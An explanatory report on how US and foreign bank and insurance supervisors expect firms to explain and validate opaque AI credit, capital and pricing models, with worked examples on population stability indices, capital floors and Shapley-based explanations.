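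The OCC used to describe its aims more broadly. Greenfield (2022), testifying for the agency to the House of Representatives, said that it supervised banks' use of AI to prevent unfair treatment of consumers and barriers to financial services, as well as threats to banks' soundness. A model that refuses loans to creditworthy people may cost a bank very little, since the bank loses only the profit on those loans.

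In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called for regulators to drop the higher bar for criticising banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the concern was that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC issued its framework for examiners, in which it renames AI "super intelligence", on 4 November 2026. The framework mostly covers generative and agentic systems, while SR 26-2 still covers other models. It has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. The last column of the table below applies each pillar to a language model that handles loan applications.

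| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A question about the lending system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it refuse an applicant, or only recommend a refusal? |
| Risk | What happens if its output is not fit for purpose | How many people could it wrongly refuse before anyone noticed? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Does a loan officer approve each refusal? |
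| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Who checks its decisions after the vendor updates it? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, recovers and keeps working | Can staff process applications without it? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Does the same application get the same decision on repeated runs? |

The framework also gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank may weigh, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers, the system's autonomy and "explainability". A use that is hard to explain would presumably fall in a higher tier and so face stronger controls, but it is not ruled out.

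The framework's compliance section says that AI's opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, but that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also adjust how often and how independently it checks a system, depending on how fast the system changes and how much its answers vary between runs. Both the changes and the variation are problems with a rented language model. For example, a validation report may describe a version that the vendor has already replaced.

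This framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

### Refused applicants and stand-ins for race

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework in late November. The group argues that the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible. The article relies on the group's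 material and includes no reply from the OCC.

The criticism is partly fair. The framework mentions the difficulty of explaining outcomes, but as one compliance problem among many. But ECOA already requires lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, regardless of what examiners' documents contain. Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, which would largely repeat that requirement. It also wants independent audits of lending models, which would add something new.

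Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, objects that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also objects that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary gives some support to the second objection. The framework suggests that a board may set a risk appetite for AI (how much of the risk the bank will accept), but its opening pages tell examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and do not require a separate appetite. The summary also shows that the framework mentions boards, but only in a list of things they "may" do.

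Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr spoke about AI twice in November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* on the 12th and *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* on the 16th. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports Barr's warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending when banks use them to assess applicants. A model that never receives an applicant's race may therefore still rely on data that stands in for it.

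Explanations built for refusal letters are poor at detecting this. Marginal Shapley values would show that rent history mattered, but not what it stood in for. Conditional values can reveal a possible stand-in, as they did with short credit histories and age in the earlier example. Validators can use them to check for race only if they have data on race or a reasonable estimate of it.

State banking regulators have their own examiners, and in September 2026 they gave banks a guide to how those examiners may assess AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports. The guide covers the generative systems that the federal guidance leaves out and appeared almost seven weeks before the OCC's framework.

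### A validation file for an opaque credit model

None of these texts prescribes the contents of a validation file. The middle column below lists what SR 26-2 describes as sound or effective, and the right-hand column lists what banks commonly put in the file.

| Part of the file | In SR 26-2 | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Enough information to understand the model's risks | Owner, version, permitted uses, risk rating, date of last validation |
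| Development evidence | Purpose, data, assumptions, testing | The rejected alternatives, and how developers treated past applicants with no repayment record |
| Conceptual soundness | Theory, or checks such as "interpretability measures" or benchmarking | SHAP rankings, plots of the output against each input, a simpler rival model |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparison of estimates with real results | AUC, and predicted against actual default rates in each score band |
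| Monitoring | Checks for changes in customers, data and markets | Numerical limits that trigger a review |
| Effective challenge | Critical analysis by people able to get changes made | A list of findings, each with an owner and a deadline |
| Vendor models | Understanding of the design, data and performance, even if the code is secret | The vendor's documents and the bank's own tests |

The numerical limits need care. Many banks track changes in their applicants with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the developers built the model:

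PSI = sum over bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action. Suppose the example bank uses two bands, approved and refused, and the share of applicants it refuses rises from 10% to 20%. The index is 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08, so the monitoring report would show nothing that needed attention even though the refusal rate had doubled. Narrower bands or a separate limit on the refusal rate could catch the change.

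For a language model, the file would also need the results of repeated runs and a record of the vendor's updates. SR 26-2 doesn't apply to language models, but the OCC's framework points examiners to both issues.

Neither the guidance nor the OCC's framework sets out how to test the explanations behind refusal letters. A careful bank would add to the model's file its attribution settings and the results of rerunning the model with each cited input changed. It would also record where each input came from, because, as PYMNTS points out, a lender must name the company that supplied a consumer report that contributed to a refusal. If an examiner finds a problem, these pages may matter more than the rest of the file, because a letter that gives a false reason breaks the law, whereas a bank can depart from SR 26-2 without criticism.

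## What supervisors elsewhere ask, and the stricter rules for capital models

Several supervisors outside the United States address model explanations more directly than the US agencies do, but they rarely say how good an explanation has to be. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned "explainability" by name, and the others covered it indirectly, through duties that a bank could hardly meet if nobody understood its model.

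### Duties that assume an explanation

Under many of the guidelines, directors and senior managers should understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and independent validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound. The developers of a large neural network used for credit could describe its layers, data and training, but could say little about its logic.

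If supervisors read such rules strictly, deep neural networks might not meet them, because nobody can conclusively trace an output to combinations of inputs. *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the FSI paper published by cdbf.ch, argues that strict application would in effect prohibit the most advanced models. In practice, supervisors evidently allow some machine learning. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, has used it to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk.

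Under the guidelines, banks should also rate each model's risk and check the riskier models more often and more thoroughly. Complexity and possible harm to customers both raise the rating, so the demand for an explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find ironic. It is still a reasonable way to use validators' time, because a bank has less need to investigate a model that its staff already understand.

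It is less clear how to apply rules about changes to a model. Banks must follow set procedures when they change one, but some AI models update themselves as new data arrive, and the guidelines don't specify which updates count as changes. Even a small update can change a decision, as in the earlier example, where retraining changed one weight and the bank refused an applicant who had followed its advice. A bank that reviewed only changes of method would have missed that update.

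Most of these duties concern people inside the bank. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend adding duties to customers, such as telling them when AI affects a decision, explaining simply how it contributed and giving them a way to complain. They also point out that most existing rules do not distinguish between the explanations that managers, consumers and supervisors need.

### Accepting less explanation for better predictions

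The FSI paper lists two limits of post-hoc explanations for opaque models, besides the inaccuracy, instability and misleading results mentioned earlier. An explanation that holds for one set of cases may fail for a wider population, and there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The paper suggests that supervisors may need to require several methods for the same model. Because different methods often disagree, this would help only if the bank decided beforehand which question each method was meant to answer.

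The paper then considers how supervisors might relax the requirement. A modest first step, from a 2023 report by the European Banking Authority (EBA), is to have banks avoid unnecessary complexity. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones, including in scenarios with very different inputs. This is close to the milder of Rudin's two proposed policies.

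The bolder step is a waiver. A bank could use a model that falls short of the supervisor's standard for explanations if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also need safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, some of them by outsiders;
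- continuous monitoring of its outputs;
- tighter control of data and more human oversight;
- "circuit breakers", which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban on such models could keep banks from improving their risk management and customer service. They don't say how large a "limited" shortfall can be or how much better "significantly" better is. cdbf.ch advises caution about the idea of a "limited" shortfall.

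On credit data, whether a bank qualified for the waiver could depend on which simple model it chose for comparison. Boosted trees clearly outperformed logistic regression on six of the datasets that Baesens and colleagues used, but they did not outperform an additive model on the Lending Club loans. A supervisor who offered waivers would therefore need to require comparison with a strong interpretable model. The FSI paper itself cites doubts raised in a Canadian report about whether complex models always predict better.

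The proposed safeguards are also better at catching changes than at catching mistakes present from the start. If the example network's hidden unit overstated the risk, stability tests would miss it because the network would be consistently wrong. Monitoring would also miss it because the bank never lends to the affected applicants. An explanation of the network would at least show the validators that the unit exists and give them a reason to check it.

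### How five supervisors describe an adequate explanation

Supervisors have mostly chosen flexible standards, in which the explanation a bank needs depends on what it uses the model for.

| Supervisor and text | Status | What the bank should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), SS1/23 | Issued May 2023 | How the model works, in non-technical terms |
| Canada: Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Guideline E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | As much as the model's intended use requires |
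| Singapore: Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), AI risk guidelines | Start in stages, October 2027 and October 2028 | In the 2025 draft, an amount that depends on the assessed risk |
| Switzerland: Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), Guidance 08/2024 | Issued December 2024 | What drives the results, and how they change under different conditions |
| United Arab Emirates: central bank, model management standards | Issued November 2022 | A model from a third party, fully |

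The PRA describes "explainability" as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The example bank could easily explain its model this way by saying that it refuses anyone with both high debts and a recent late payment. A non-technical account of a large network has to leave out a great deal, and may convince a listener even if it is wrong. The PRA does not forbid models that are hard to explain, but it counts the difficulty as one factor in a model's complexity, and complexity can bring closer scrutiny.

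OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) gives the most detail on when a bank should think about explanations. Before anyone builds the model, its owner considers how much explanation is needed and whether a "black box" approach calls for other controls. Developers follow requirements that may vary with the model's purpose and autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then check that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". When the bank puts the model into use, it gives the explanations to the people who need them.

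OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance on the subject during a consultation, according to the letter it published with *Guideline E-23*. The 2023 draft expected validators to make sure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model. The final text instead ties the standard to the model's intended use, and lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating controls or can justify using the model anyway. The guideline does not define an appropriate explanation, so two banks could set very different standards for the same kind of loan.

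OSFI's guideline covers more models than the US guidance. Its definition includes methods based on judgment, so it would cover a scorecard whose points staff chose by experience, which the US text might leave out. The guideline also makes no exception for generative AI, but a bank may exempt models whose risk is negligible.

MAS issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance. Institutions can phase in the guidelines, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists October 2027 for the rules on oversight and risk management systems and October 2028 for controls over an AI system's life cycle. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the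 November 2025 draft, places explanations under the life cycle controls. If the final guidelines do the same, MAS's expectations on explanations will not apply in full until late 2028.

Under an older set of MAS principles, institutions that use AI should already let people, including refused applicants, enquire about decisions that affect them, appeal and request a review. MAS has also observed that few established methods exist for explaining the output of generative AI, which may be one reason to give institutions two years.

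FINMA is concerned that a bank cannot critically assess results that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce. When a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA, FINMA looked more closely at how well the firm could explain its system. It examined what drove the results and how the system behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust. A bank can prepare for much of this by running its model on altered applications.

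The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest of these rules. A bank must treat any third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for its purpose. Japan's supervisor, by contrast, accepts that validators of a vendor's model may have to work from the best information available. The Emirati rule gives banks a strong reason to demand documents from vendors, but taken literally it would exclude nearly every rented language model. It also covers only third-party models, so a bank that built an equally opaque network itself would instead have to meet the central bank's more general standards.

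An earlier FSI paper, *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), suggested that supervisors state what they expect of explanations and advise on how to choose explanation techniques and assess whether they work. OSFI has stated its expectations in general terms, but its guideline has no advice on choosing or assessing techniques.

### Models that set a bank's own capital

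A bank's capital is, roughly, the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Supervisors set a minimum, which most banks calculate with standard percentages for each type of loan. A bank with permission can use its own estimates of default instead. The Basel Committee calls this the internal ratings-based approach.

For each dollar lent to individuals, the calculation is in essence

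capital = share lost when a borrower defaults × (default rate in a very bad year − expected default rate)

The Basel formula uses the expected default rate to calculate the rate in a very bad year, one that should occur once in a thousand years. Suppose a bank has $100 million of unsecured personal loans and loses 60% of the money whenever a borrower defaults. If it expects 4% of borrowers to default, the bad-year rate is 15.6% and the required capital is about $6.9 million. If its model wrongly predicts 2%, the bad-year rate is 12.3%, the required capital is $6.2 million, and the losses expected in a normal year fall from $2.4 million to $1.2 million. Counting both capital and expected losses, the bank would set aside about a fifth too little.

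A mistake of nearly this size is possible, since the pretrained network TabPFN-3 underestimated default rates by 1.42 percentage points on average. A bank has its own reasons to catch such an error in lending, because it loses money on loans that go bad. But if the error is in a capital calculation, it saves the bank money until a bad year, when its creditors or the public may bear the cost. Supervisors therefore have less reason to trust the bank's own judgment that a capital model is good enough.

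The Basel Committee warned about "black box" models in 2001, when it first proposed letting banks use their own ratings. International standards now require a capital model to be conceptually sound, fit for its intended use and good at predicting. The board and senior management are ultimately responsible for understanding the limits of the model's results, and the bank must document the model's design and assumptions.

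Some of these standards are especially hard for AI to meet. The Dutch central bank and markets authority note that a capital model's estimates must be "plausible and intuitive", while AI sometimes gives results that are not intuitive but are more accurate. The asthma rule in the pneumonia case shows why supervisors are wary. An unexpected pattern in a capital model could likewise reflect either a real fact about borrowers or a past policy of the bank, and staff cannot find out which unless they can see the pattern.

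European supervisors have nevertheless not ruled out machine learning in capital models. The EBA's 2023 report acknowledges that complex models may perform better but are harder to understand, and lists explanation methods that banks reported using, including counterfactual explanations. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025.

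Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise for accurate models that nobody can explain well. Supervisors could allow these models only for certain types of risk and loan, or limit how far the models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Basel III, the current international standard, already has such a limit, called an output floor. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

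The existing floor applies to the bank's total capital requirement, so it may not limit how much a single opaque model lowers that requirement. Suppose the standard method would require $100 million of capital each for a bank's personal loans and its mortgages. An opaque network cuts the figure for personal loans to $50 million, and a simple model leaves the figure for mortgages unchanged. The total is $150 million, above the floor of $145 million, so the floor has no effect. If the supervisor set a separate floor for the network at 80% of the standard figure, the bank would have to hold $80 million against its personal loans.

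A floor limits the damage from a bad capital model without anyone having to explain the model. But it also limits the benefit of a good one, because a bank whose estimates are already at the floor can't reduce its capital requirement further by improving them. Floors don't help refused applicants, who need to know the true reason for the decision, which a limit on the model's output can't provide.

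### Insurers and the people they insure

Insurers use models to set prices and to estimate how much money they need for future claims. If a model underprices a risk, the insurer can lose money for years before the claims arrive. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets the global standards for insurance supervision, published a paper on AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require insurers to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully, especially outcomes that materially affect consumers or an insurer's solvency. Auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders.

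The IAIS suggests that insurers pair complex systems with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME, or consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools fall short. If an insurer still uses a system it cannot explain as well as it would like, it should add guardrails and human oversight and document them. A system that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

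The IAIS suggests only that insurers consider simpler models for high-risk decisions where explanation tools have limits. All these tools have limits, so as a strict rule this would require simpler models for every high-risk decision. The IAIS doesn't say how an insurer should find out whether a tool falls short in a given case, but the tests described earlier, such as changing the inputs that an explanation names, would be a start.

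The IAIS also makes the useful suggestion that an insurer could restrict complex AI to challenging and refining a traditional model. If the example bank made its decisions with the additive sum and used the network only as a benchmark, staff who found the missing interaction could add it to the sum. Every decision would still come from a model they could read.

The IAIS also gives a sample message to a policyholder, in which SHAP attributes the premium 40% to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. People can easily misread these percentages because they depend on a reference that the message leaves out. For the refused loan applicant, Shapley values give the late payment 50% of the total when the reference has no adverse factor, and 0% when the reference also has a late payment. The share for high debts rises from 41% to 87.5%. If a poor driving record adds $200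 to the average premium and a safe car takes off $200, the total difference is zero and the percentages can't be calculated. A message that gave dollar amounts and named the reference would avoid this problem without being longer.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) consulted on an opinion about AI in February 2025 and completed it that August. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the draft, along with texts from MAS and FINMA, among those that already adjust the explanation they require to the risk of the use.

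### A toolkit for testing explanations

Supervisors who ask for explanations also have to be able to judge them. The FSI paper warns that training staff to do this will be hard, since even interpretable models can be difficult to understand. *Project Noor* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, describes a plan to build a prototype that supervisors could use to examine a bank's AI models independently. The prototype would show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision was to changes in them, and help supervisors check that a bank treats similar customers consistently. The partners were the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

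The project does not aim to set a standard, and banks remain responsible for explaining their own models. But a supervisor with a working tool could test a model directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, instead of relying on the explanations the bank chose to submit. The bank would have to give the supervisor access to the model, which may be impossible if the bank rents it from a vendor.

Noor has not yet produced any results to judge it by. In September 2026 the Hong Kong authority's chief executive, Eddie Yue, said that testing would begin the following quarter and that the toolkit would launch early in 2027 (李, 2026, *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出*). Saudi Arabia's central bank had already joined the partners. Yue also described the toolkit as a way for the industry to assess whether its uses of AI are reliable and explainable, so banks may end up running the same tests as their supervisors.
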